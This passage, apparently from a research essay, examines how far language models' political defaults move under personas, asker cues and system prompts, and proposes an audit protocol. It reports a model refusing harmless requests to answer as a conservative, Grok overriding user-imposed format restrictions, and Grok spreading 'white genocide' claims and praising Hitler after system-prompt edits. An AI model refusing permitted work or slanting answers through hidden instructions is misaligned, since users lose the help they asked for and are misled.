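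The evidence is better for some languages than for others. In Slovenian, at medium strength, the model still gave usable answers to almost all 62 propositions. In Turkish, pushing the model in the liberal direction raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, so the score was based on fewer than half of the propositions. The Slovenian result still suggests that the model's political direction is at least partly independent of language.

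A single direction may also combine distinct political concepts. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn of this problem in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, and use several dimensions instead of one political axis. Their concern is reasonable for models that favour both a bigger welfare state and law and order. Zhang writes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it is also unclear how these representations contribute to a model's decisions.

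### Is there a private view behind the role?

If a model kept an opinion of its own while playing a part, researchers might find it by measuring what the model represents as true. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) did this kind of experiment in *Persona Perspectives*, although their aim was to test safety monitors. Using no system prompt, they trained probes on uncontroversial true and false statements, such as ones giving the right or wrong genre for a Stanley Kubrick film. The probes separated the two with 94–99% accuracy. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B the instruction "Respond as an American conservative Republican" or its liberal equivalent, and applied the same probes to controversial claims.

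With no persona, the probes classified as true most claims that liberals typically endorse. Under the conservative persona, the median probability of "true" for these claims fell well below 50% on all three types of probe. Moral judgements shifted even more. For actions that conservatives typically approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one.

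The probe readings mostly changed with the role. If they had stayed the same while the answers changed, that would have been good evidence of a view behind the role. There may be no such view, or these probes may measure what is true from the role's standpoint. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that a better probe might work across personas, so the result doesn't rule out a hidden view.

Even under the conservative persona, many conservative claims still registered as untrue, and the model rarely denied climate change. The probes also stayed accurate on most ordinary facts, but this is limited evidence because conservatives and liberals agree about facts such as the genre of Kubrick's films, so neither persona would be expected to change how the model represents them. A persona who rejects a plain fact, such as someone who believes the Earth is flat, would be a better test.

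The experiment also shows that "the model's own view" can depend on which internal measure one chooses. The researchers placed 9,493 common words on two scales, liberal–conservative and good–bad. Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75). Under the conservative persona, the correlation was −0.79, and with no persona it was 0.02. So by default this model seems neutral about the liberal and conservative labels, but leans liberal on specific claims.

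### "Ideological depth"

Kabir (2025) proposes in *When Models Refuse* that models differ in *ideological depth*, which combines how reliably a model follows political instructions with how many internal political features it has. A *sparse autoencoder* finds these features by splitting the model's activations into many components, each ideally standing for one concept. In Kabir's test of 126 political questions, Gemma 2 9B readily answered as either a liberal or a conservative, while Llama 3.1 8B often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social topics.

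For each statement, Gemma had on average 7.3 times as many active features as Llama. Kabir then switched off 71 political features in Gemma, and its refusals rose sharply. The paper concludes that a model can refuse a harmless political request because it lacks the ability to answer, rather than because of a safety rule. If so, a similar lack of ability might be one reason some models' stances stop shifting under stronger personas.

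The figure of 7.3 should be treated with caution because it includes every feature that was active on political statements, whether or not the feature was political. Gemma's lead is about two to one when counting features that respond more to one side than the other, and 71 to 16, or about 4.4 to one, among the features Kabir selected for closer study. The two autoencoders also came from different projects, and the number of active features depends partly on how the developers trained the autoencoders. A good control for the refusal result would be to switch off 71 equally active features unrelated to politics. Kabir acknowledges that removing features may have damaged some of Gemma's general ability.

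Other experiments suggest that Llama 3.1 8B can represent a conservative perspective. In the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, which used it as the main model, a one-line persona changed the relations between its concepts in much the same way as they differ between liberal and conservative texts (a correlation of 0.67). It also moved a long way to the economic right when Bernardelle and colleagues used the label "right-authoritarian". Its refusals in Kabir's test may therefore have been due more to the topics and the instructions than to a lack of ability.

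The name "depth" is also misleading if it suggests conviction. A model scores high by expressing both sides well, so the score reflects its range more than how firmly it holds a position.

### Strong and weak opinions in people

Political scientists have long had a similar problem with human respondents. In 1964, Philip Converse analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides, for example on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Their answers in 1956 predicted those in 1958 and 1960 about equally well, whereas if their opinions had been changing gradually, the 1958 predictions should have been better. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on this question and that the rest answered more or less at random. Such answers became known as *non-attitudes*.

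In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead that most people have several, often conflicting, considerations about an issue and answer based on those that come to mind. Earlier questions, recent news and interviewer effects can change which considerations these are. Suppose someone has seven considerations in favour of a tax and three against, and answers according to the first that comes to mind. If each is equally likely to come first, this person will support the tax 70% of the time, and their answers will vary because they have mixed feelings rather than none.

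A language model that gives one answer 70% of the time may have learned arguments for both sides, or it may be nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards one option because of its wording. Rewording the question and reversing the proposition would help distinguish these cases, since a preference based on the arguments should survive both changes.

Psychologists also measure the strength of an attitude separately from its direction. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty define a strong attitude as one that lasts, resists attack, and influences both thought and behaviour. Two people who "somewhat agree" with a policy can differ greatly in all of these ways. One could, with caution, treat a model's default as the direction of its attitude and low elasticity as its strength.

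This comparison is fair for some kinds of steering. If a counterargument doesn't change a model's answer, the answer has resisted attack in roughly Krosnick and Petty's sense. But the comparison fails for personas, because people can play a part without changing their minds. A committed socialist may argue the conservative side of a debate very well without having weak socialist convictions. Likewise, a large shift under "answer as a conservative" is not evidence that the default was weak. Cues about the asker are somewhere in between, since people also soften their opinions for an audience without giving them up.

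Durability is also hard to compare. Even a weak default will be the same in six months if the company doesn't change the model, and a researcher who tests a replacement is testing a different model.

### When the role ends

One way to test whether a stance is held or played is to check whether it returns when a role ends. For a language model, this test is informative only if the role ends within the same conversation. In a new conversation without the persona, the default will return because the persona changed only the prompt, not the model.

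A researcher could have a model answer questions as a conservative, tell it that the role-play is over, and then ask for its own view on new questions. A comparison conversation of the same length would follow the same steps with a non-political role. If the model's final answers are further right after the conservative role, the earlier text is still affecting them, and the default is less robust than the first position implies.

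A full return to the default would be harder to interpret, because "The role-play is over" is also an instruction to be the assistant again. We would expect the same result whether the assistant is another role or the model has resumed its own opinion. The test could therefore be evidence against a firm default, but it couldn't show that the default is the model's own opinion.

### A hundred and forty-eight thousand Swedish texts

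Researchers can also test whether the stance appears in tasks that don't ask for an opinion. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write about issues in Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from voting-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks based on real requests to chatbots, such as essays, press releases and social media captions. Each prompt had a "neutral" version, one that called the proposal a good idea, and one that called it a bad idea. There were 148,302 prompts in total, all in Swedish.

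Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favour of the proposal to entirely against it, with a separate category for refusals. Human coders had not yet completed the planned check. The table shows the number of issues, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts fell into the same category under the neutral prompts.

| Model | Entirely in favour | Mostly in favour | Balanced or neutral | Against |
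|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

No model argued mostly against any of the proposals, which included leaving the EU and leaving NATO. The prompts probably explain much of this. One example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already assumes a side. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which points in the opposite political direction. Their texts seem to have followed the proposal more than any political view.

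This also affects the study's comparison with Sweden's parties. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. But a model that supports left-wing and right-wing proposals alike will also end up there. The average distances between models and parties, 1.45 to 1.92 points, are hard to interpret too, because the parties' positions were all ±1 or ±2. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be between one and two points from every party.

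Comparisons between models are more convincing, because all six had the same prompts. Grok averaged −0.46 on the third legal gender, far below the other five, and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, far above them. A stronger tendency to agree can't explain both results, because they differ from the other models' in opposite directions. Grok also wrote more favourably about several restrictive proposals on migration and crime. These differences seem to reflect a disposition that affects ordinary writing, at least in the weak sense of what a model tends to do.

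The texts don't show that the disposition belongs to the model instead of a character that its developer designed. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, notes that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be more in line with his own political views. A company could achieve that by training a particular assistant character, and the texts would look the same as if the disposition were the model's own. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who uses Grok to write about migration.

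The default stance depended on the task as well as the model. Of Grok's 77 texts on the third legal gender, 12 argued for it, 37 argued against it, 25 were balanced and three were refusals. Adding one phrase to the prompt could override most defaults. When the prompt described a proposal as a bad idea, the models argued against it in 97–99% of their texts, and when it described the proposal as a good idea, they argued for it in 83–93%. People would expect this from a writing assistant, as they would from a speechwriter, who need not believe every speech.

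The study only partly tests whether models take a stance without being asked for one, because some of its 77 tasks ask for "a short opinion" and others, such as manifestos and speeches, invite advocacy. The remaining tasks, such as explanations, reports and guides, do not. Bruinsma and colleagues plan to compare these types of task but have not yet done so. If Grok differs from the other models as much in its explanations as in its manifestos, its lean can't be only a response to prompts that ask it to take a side.

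## Is it good or bad for a model to be easily steered?

Whether high steerability is desirable depends a lot on who writes the instruction. When a prompt called a Swedish policy proposal a bad idea, the models in Bruinsma and colleagues' study almost always gave answers opposing it. Someone who wants help with a speech would welcome this steerability, but it would also let a company that builds a news assistant on one of these models slant its answers with a hidden line in the system prompt.

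### Steerable pluralism

The usual argument for high steerability starts from the fact that people disagree about values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects whichever perspective the prompt specifies from a given set, which might include cultures, values or schools of political thought.

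Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model is of little use to people who don't share its outlook if it has been trained so heavily towards that outlook that it can't adopt another. They mention writing assistance, mental health support and simulated debates as tasks where people need a model to take on different perspectives. For example, the conservative magazine described earlier could build a useful assistant on the invented model A but not on B, which barely responds to the instruction.

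*Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies steerable pluralism to organisations that want a model to follow their own decision policies. In one domain, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the policy, so accuracy alone did not show whether a model was following the policy faithfully. A model could, for example, approve the right loans for reasons that the bank's policy forbids, and the bank might notice only when an unusual application arrived.

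Somebody also has to decide which attributes are acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues would rule out some, such as hate speech, but concede that any such list will be partly arbitrary. They also warn that broad attributes can produce stereotypes. For example, two models in Fu and colleagues' experiment seemed to respond to a stereotype of conservatives instead of the user's stated opinion.

The definition doesn't specify who chooses the attribute. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steerable pluralism with "user sovereignty" and describes the model as a "steerable container" for values. But M(x, a) is the same function whether *a* comes from the user, a developer or the company that trained the model.

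### Flattery, echo chambers and fixed slants

A model may be easy to steer because training rewarded it for agreeing with people. If so, as Bućan and colleagues put it, a high dispersion score measures compliance rather than pluralism. The practical difference is whether the user asked for the change. Someone who requests the conservative case for a tax cut knows that the answer will be one-sided, but a user who mentions being a Republican and then asks whether the tax cut is a good idea may not realise that the mention affected the answer.

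Even steering that users ask for may be bad for them. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) quotes Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, who asks whether it is good or bad if an AI that you choose for its values "only tells you things you already believe". That worry is reasonable, but users can also easily ask a steerable model for the other side's best argument. Which effect is larger depends on what people ask for, and experiments that put personas into system prompts can't measure that.

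A model that is hard to steer gives everyone roughly the same answers, so an audit of its default describes what most people will read, and a hidden instruction does less damage. But users can't correct a slant they dislike. Bućan and colleagues consider this the more serious failure. They argue that anyone who controls the system prompt can move a default, but if no prompt gets a model to a certain position, the only remedies are retraining it or changing its activations directly.

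Low steerability also has several possible causes, not all of them good. A model may be hard to steer because it applies consistent principles or because it habitually refuses political requests. DeepSeek V3.1 moved least in the Zagreb audit. Bućan and colleagues suggest that censorship may have contributed, since other researchers have documented content filtering in Chinese models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. This explanation is speculative because a general political quiz is a poor test of such filtering.

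Rigid models could still serve people with different values if companies offered a variety of them. Hall finds this attractive because no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone, although it would bring back the echo chambers. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he writes that, without better tools for measuring bias, technology executives effectively decide the ideological direction of their models. He thinks the result could be either healthy competition between informed viewpoints or a media system controlled by billionaires.

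### Does the default matter if an instruction can move it?

Bućan and colleagues open their paper by claiming that a model's default stance "barely matters in deployment". Their claim is reasonable for products with a political system prompt. Readers who use a conservative magazine's assistant never see the underlying model's default stance, so they would learn little from an audit of it.

Many people use a chatbot without giving it any political instruction. Suppose 5% of model A's users steer it, half of them in each direction. The other 95% will get the left-coded answer 70% of the time, and the share across all users will be 69.3%. For model B, which is much harder to steer, the share is 69.9%. Steerability makes a big difference to the few users who steer, but it hardly changes what the public as a whole reads. But if the provider moved A's default from 70% to 60%, the 95% who don't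 steer would get the left-coded answer ten percentage points less often.

The 5% figure is invented, but there is some evidence that ordinary use doesn't change the default much. In the Princeton audit of real ChatGPT accounts, answers barely moved towards the user's side when memory of earlier chats was on.

Bućan and colleagues attribute only a small share of the variation to the choice of model. This is weak support for their claim, because almost all of their conditions included a persona and most real conversations may not. They accept that static audits are still necessary as a starting point for measuring movement, and that platform operators and developers, not end users, mostly control the system prompt.

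Whether it is good for a model to be easily steered depends partly on who controls the instruction. If users control it, they can correct a default they dislike, provided they know that they can. If a developer controls it, the developer can replace the default for everyone who uses the product. A hidden conservative instruction would cut the share of left-coded answers from 70% to 20% in model A, but only to 60% in model B. The additional 40-point shift in model A benefits users who want it but is a risk to readers who don't know about it.

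Steerability matters least when the provider writes the instructions, because the provider can also retrain the model. So a model that resists system prompts protects its users from the developers who build on it, but not from the provider.

Sometimes no person writes the instructions that steer a model. Bućan and colleagues discuss assistants that build a profile from a user's past conversations and then refine it automatically. Unlike a handwritten profile, an automatic one has no author who can answer for it, and the user it is meant to represent may have no way to read it. They also discuss a school tutor, where parents, the school, the provider and regulators could all reasonably claim the right to set the default, and the pupils are the least able to object. An audit can't settle who should set the default, but it can establish how far the tutor's stance could move, so the parties know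 how much is at stake.

### A request for neutrality

Hall and fellow political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer studied how Americans perceive chatbots' politics. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, then showed people the answers in pairs without naming the models. They collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

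Harrison reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived it in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI came second, despite advertising its commitment to unbiased answers.

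The researchers then added a short request for neutrality to the models' instructions. Readers found these answers better and less slanted, and said they trusted them more. The effect on perceived slant was especially clear among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

Harrison gives two example answers about the death penalty. One, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolition on the grounds that every life is valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. The other, from a Google model given the neutrality request, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that US states disagree. The two answers illustrate the difference well, but they come from different models, so they aren't a before-and-after comparison.

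The request's effect on the models' stance is less clear. The neutral answers used more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex". An answer could keep its original emphasis, add that the issue is complex, and seem fairer to readers. Because the study measured perceptions, it can't fully separate a change of tone from a change of position. Asking for neutrality also doesn't reliably reduce bias. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling ChatGPT and Gemini models to be "neutral and unbiased" did very little to reduce their preference for themselves.

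Hall acknowledges that an answer can seem neutral without being correct, and that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant. He also points out that a neutral stance may favour the status quo, which is itself a slant. Sorensen and colleagues have a similar concern about models that present every reasonable view. If the designers count too many views as reasonable, the model will give weak positions more credit than they deserve.

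This experiment gives some support to both sides of the dispute about defaults. One short instruction changed how readers saw the answers, as the Zagreb researchers would expect. But the readers didn't write that instruction. A company that added it to its system prompt would change the default for every user, including those who would never think to ask for neutrality.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

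Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the best-known case of a provider using this power with bad results. It replies publicly on the social network X, so its answers reach many readers who gave it no instructions. In May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation to dictate its response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

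In July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. In a longer explanation, the company said Grok had echoed extremist users because of a set of instructions, including one to match the tone of the post it was replying to. If that is right, xAI's instructions did harm partly by making Grok more accommodating to users.

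Neither incident was a controlled experiment. The evidence about the causes comes mainly from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a prompt it could quickly delete rather than the model itself. Still, the speed of the changes makes xAI's explanation plausible, since retraining a model usually takes much longer than editing a prompt.

A provider can also use the system prompt to limit how far users can steer a model. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, quote a line from a 2025 Grok prompt about subjective political questions that try to force a certain format or a partisan response. Under this prompt, Grok "may ignore those user-imposed restrictions" and look for a non-partisan view instead. This makes it harder to trick Grok into an embarrassing statement, but also harder for a user to get a partisan answer on purpose. It could also affect audits, because a questionnaire that demands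 "agree" or "disagree" imposes this kind of restriction. Grok's results might then differ between X and a developer interface without the prompt.

Publishing the prompts was an improvement because outsiders could then see some of the instructions behind Grok's answers, but most people who read a reply on X will never look up the prompts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI says ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how the company tests this. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. On the US–Mexico border, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version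 says the country "is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to engage without a good reason

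OpenAI's test uses neutral prompts to measure the model's default stance and slanted prompts to measure how far it moves under pressure. The pressure comes only from the wording of the user's question, so the test doesn't cover what happens when a developer puts a political persona in the system prompt. The scoring exempts one-sided answers that the user requested, so movement counts as a fault only when the user didn't ask for it.

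OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of the older models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even OpenAI's reference answers scored above zero.

OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones, while Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative asker moved models much further than a progressive one. Both results could be true of the same model, because OpenAI scores how biased an answer is rather than how far it has moved. If a model starts left of centre, a push to the left makes it more one-sided, while a push to the right first moves it towards the centre. OpenAI's score is also limited because it combines five faults into one number, which doesn't show the direction of a lean.

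OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias, but it acknowledges that most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. These results date from October 2025 and cover models that OpenAI has since replaced.

Pressure can also make a model more committed without changing which side it is on. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through role-play scenarios that pressed them to decide, but not for one side in particular. The scenarios became more demanding over four stages, for example by adding a deadline and asking what was non-negotiable. On a scale from 0 to 5, judges' average rating of how firmly the models took a stance rose from 3.08 for a direct political question to 4.47 during the role-play. Between the first and last stages, the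 models' political position moved by an average of only 0.61 points on a 200-point scale, and no model moved by more than 8.5.

Anthropic tests its models for political bias with a method called Paired Prompts. In November 2025, it said it had reported political bias results for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February of that year. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives an example pair, in which one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and the other asks it to argue that the Act weakens healthcare. A model scores lower on even-handedness if it writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The evaluation also measures whether the model acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses.

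This mainly tests how a model moves under instruction, specifically whether it follows both sides' requests equally well. It reveals little about the default. A model that gives the left-coded answer 95% of the time when unsteered could still get full marks for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for and against the Affordable Care Act, while one with a perfectly central default could fail by writing better essays for one side.

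The results also depend on the grader. Anthropic mostly used its own Claude models to grade the answers, and checked the grades with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest disagreement was over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one of the answers sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Whether such an answer counts as fair depends on how you define political bias, and Anthropic says there is no agreed definition and no consensus on how to measure it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

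### What the US government asks for

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order therefore allows users to steer a model but restricts hidden steering by its developers.

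OMB, the White House budget office, gives agencies guidance on the order in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). At a minimum, agencies must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, some technical documentation, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo doesn't require any test of the model's default stance or of how far it moves under pressure. An agency may ask for the results of political bias tests, for which the memo suggests prompt pairs as an example, and for information about system prompts and changes made by resellers, but it can buy a model without seeing any of this.

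Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo does give agencies some leverage, because contracts should let them terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But neutrality is hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

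The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model towards ideological goals. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal rests on the idea that people reasonably expect AI systems to aim for accurate and objective answers. Honest mistakes due to the technology's limits generally don't count as deception. Changing answers because of political or public pressure could, so a company that quietly moved its model to the right to please the administration would also be at risk.

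The proposal concerns what a company intended and disclosed. Neither a default score nor an elasticity can establish that, and the proposal doesn't include a test of either. A clear disclosure could protect the company, but only if it were prominent enough to change what consumers expect. Fine print wouldn't be enough, and publishing a system prompt on a page few users visit probably wouldn't be either.

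Critics object to the idea that a model starts out accurate and companies then distort it. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the US law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. This objection is strong for political stances, because training shapes every default, leaving no untouched version to compare a steered model with, and many questions in political audits are about values and have no accurate answer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Both objections have little force against a narrower requirement that companies tell users about any political instructions in the system prompt, since a regulator could check compliance without deciding which answers are true.

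The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal in July 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August.

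## How should an evaluation report both quantities?

Several papers already recommend parts of a report that would cover both a model's default stance and its elasticity. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying who is asking and, if the score changes, reporting the default and the response to the asker separately. Bućan and colleagues want political audits to report the starting position along with dispersion, symmetry between directions, saturation and the refusal floor, which is the lowest refusal rate any instruction produces. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match how people are likely to use a particular product. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) covers the statistics.

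The protocol in the table combines these recommendations. Some of its steps go beyond what the papers recommend, and nobody has tested the protocol as a whole.

| Step | Published basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the product, its users and the set-up | Röttger and colleagues |
| 2. Choose questions balanced between left and right | Törnberg and Schimmel, who criticise the Political Compass Test on this point |
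| 3. Measure the default over many wordings and count abstentions separately | Röttger and colleagues, for the wordings |
| 4. Add a neutral text of equal length | Bućan and colleagues, as a check on one model |
| 5. Give mirrored instructions at two or more strengths, in the system prompt and in the user's message | Bućan and colleagues, for the system prompt |
| 6. Vary who is asking | Törnberg and Schimmel |
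| 7. Compute the elasticity in each direction | None for log-odds; Bućan and colleagues recommend reporting symmetry |
| 8. Check for saturation, refusals and side effects | Bućan and colleagues; Chang and colleagues for side effects |
| 9. Calculate intervals by resampling whole questions | Miller, for treating the question as the unit |

### The product and the questions

An evaluation report should begin with the users its result applies to, such as US adults who ask a news assistant about politics in English. It should also include the model version, dates, system prompt and temperature. Bućan and colleagues collected their data over two days in May 2026 and call the results a dated snapshot.

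The evaluation should use the same temperature as the product. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0% or 100%, which triples the variance between questions.

Agreeing should be the left-coded answer on half the questions and the right-coded answer on the other half, so that a habit of agreeing doesn't look like a political lean. The Political Compass Test isn't balanced in this way. Törnberg and Schimmel coded 36 of its 62 propositions as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and six as non-political. Many of the questions should also divide the public, and the model should have no strong default on a good number of them.

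### The default and the abstentions

To measure the default, a researcher could ask each question in ten wordings, five of them with the answer options reversed, and sample five answers to each wording. The report should give the share of left-coded answers among those that take a side, the lowest and highest share for any wording, and how often the model takes no side.

Unreadable answers need a separate category. Bućan and colleagues found that their software had recorded them as "neutral". They corrected this, retried each failed question once with the same prompt, and left out any answer that failed again. The correction changed no main result by more than 0.124 points, because failures were rare. If a model refused a third of the questions, the same mistake would move its score much closer to the centre.

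### A neutral text of equal length

Any added text might change a model's answers, even if it is neutral. To tell how much of a shift comes from an instruction's political content, a researcher also needs to test a neutral text of the same length in the same place.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make financial decisions, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three set-ups. The measured probability of the intended persona was 66.5% when the agent received its instructions only at the start. Adding a legal notice of matching length at every later step made little difference (62.7%), while repeating the instructions at every step raised the probability to 87.3%.

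In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), biographical facts about a persona produced an effect of 0.88 on a measure taken from Llama 3.3 70B's activations. Unrelated facts of the same length, for example about Antarctica, produced an effect of 0.33. Over a third of the apparent persona effect could therefore have come from adding any factual text. Bućan and colleagues ran the control with unrelated facts on only one of seven models, and running it on all seven would be safer.

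A paragraph about gardening would be a better control than "Answer as a centrist", which is unsuitable because it asks for a political position. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that a centrist persona had little effect, and suggests that models in effect treat their default as centrist. That result doesn't show what effect extra text has. The control should also leave the format of the answers unchanged, since instructions about length and style made a big difference in the rerun of the Washington Post's test. Using two or three different neutral texts would reduce the risk of being misled by one that happens to affect the answers.

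### Instructions, askers and side effects

The conservative and progressive instructions should differ only in their politics, and ideally there should be several pairs written by different people. Detecting saturation requires instructions of at least two strengths in each direction.

An evaluation should put each instruction in the system prompt in one condition and in the user's message in another. The Zagreb audit covers only the system prompt. Cues about the asker should be tested in separate conditions, and Törnberg and Schimmel's two partisan sentences can be reused unchanged as those cues.

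For each instruction, the researcher reports both the elasticity and the steered share, since readers often care more about where a model ends up than how far it moved. A stronger instruction that moves the model no further suggests saturation only if the model still had room to move.

To measure side effects, an evaluation needs to give the model an instruction on one topic, such as to take a conservative position on taxes, and measure how its answers on other topics change. Telling the model that the persona has no particular view on abortion probably wouldn't stop its answers on abortion from changing. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate users who liked or disliked risk and make unrelated choices, such as between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. Changing the attitude to risk also changed these choices.

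Ren and colleagues tested five open models and found that stating the user's preference for a colour or other attribute nearly eliminated the problem. At most 3.6% of 477 scenarios still shifted by more than 15 percentage points. When the prompt stated that the user had *no* preference, between 38% and 76% of scenarios shifted that much, depending on the model.

### How many responses?

Asking 100 questions in ten wordings, with five samples per wording, produces 5,000 responses per condition. A basic design has five conditions: no instruction, and a standard and a strong instruction in each direction. This requires 25,000 responses per model. The neutral text adds 5,000, and repeating the neutral text and the four instructions in the user's message adds 25,000. Two asker cues add 10,000, and two one-topic instructions add another 10,000. The full protocol takes 75,000 responses per model,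 compared with 63,700 for all seven models in the Zagreb audit.

These responses contain much less information than their number suggests, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Survey statisticians express this as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation that lies between questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values of ρ from 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a coding benchmark. Opinion questions may differ, but with a ρ of 0.59 and 50 answers per question, the design effect is 1 + 0.59 × 49 = 29.9. The 5,000 answers in a condition are then worth about 167 independent ones. A default of 70% has a 95% interval of about 63% to 77%, whereas treating every answer as independent would give 69% to 71%.

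Resampling whole questions produces a reliable confidence interval. A computer draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each one, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can do this resampling and estimate how many questions a study needs. A proposition and its reversed version should stay together in the draw. When Miller took account of related questions in a reading test, the standard error tripled.

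Resampling only the questions still ignores uncertainty about the choice of wordings. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this uncertainty doesn't shrink as researchers add questions. In his safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that allowed for such choices. Researchers can resample the wordings too, but ten is a small sample, so the range across wordings is also worth reporting.

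Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before spending the budget. Sampling the same question repeatedly is often the worst use of that budget. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a pilot-guided plan with the same budget. When an AI judge has to score free-text answers, it may be best to spend more on judges. In Messing's safety example, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the choice of wording for less than 0.5%.

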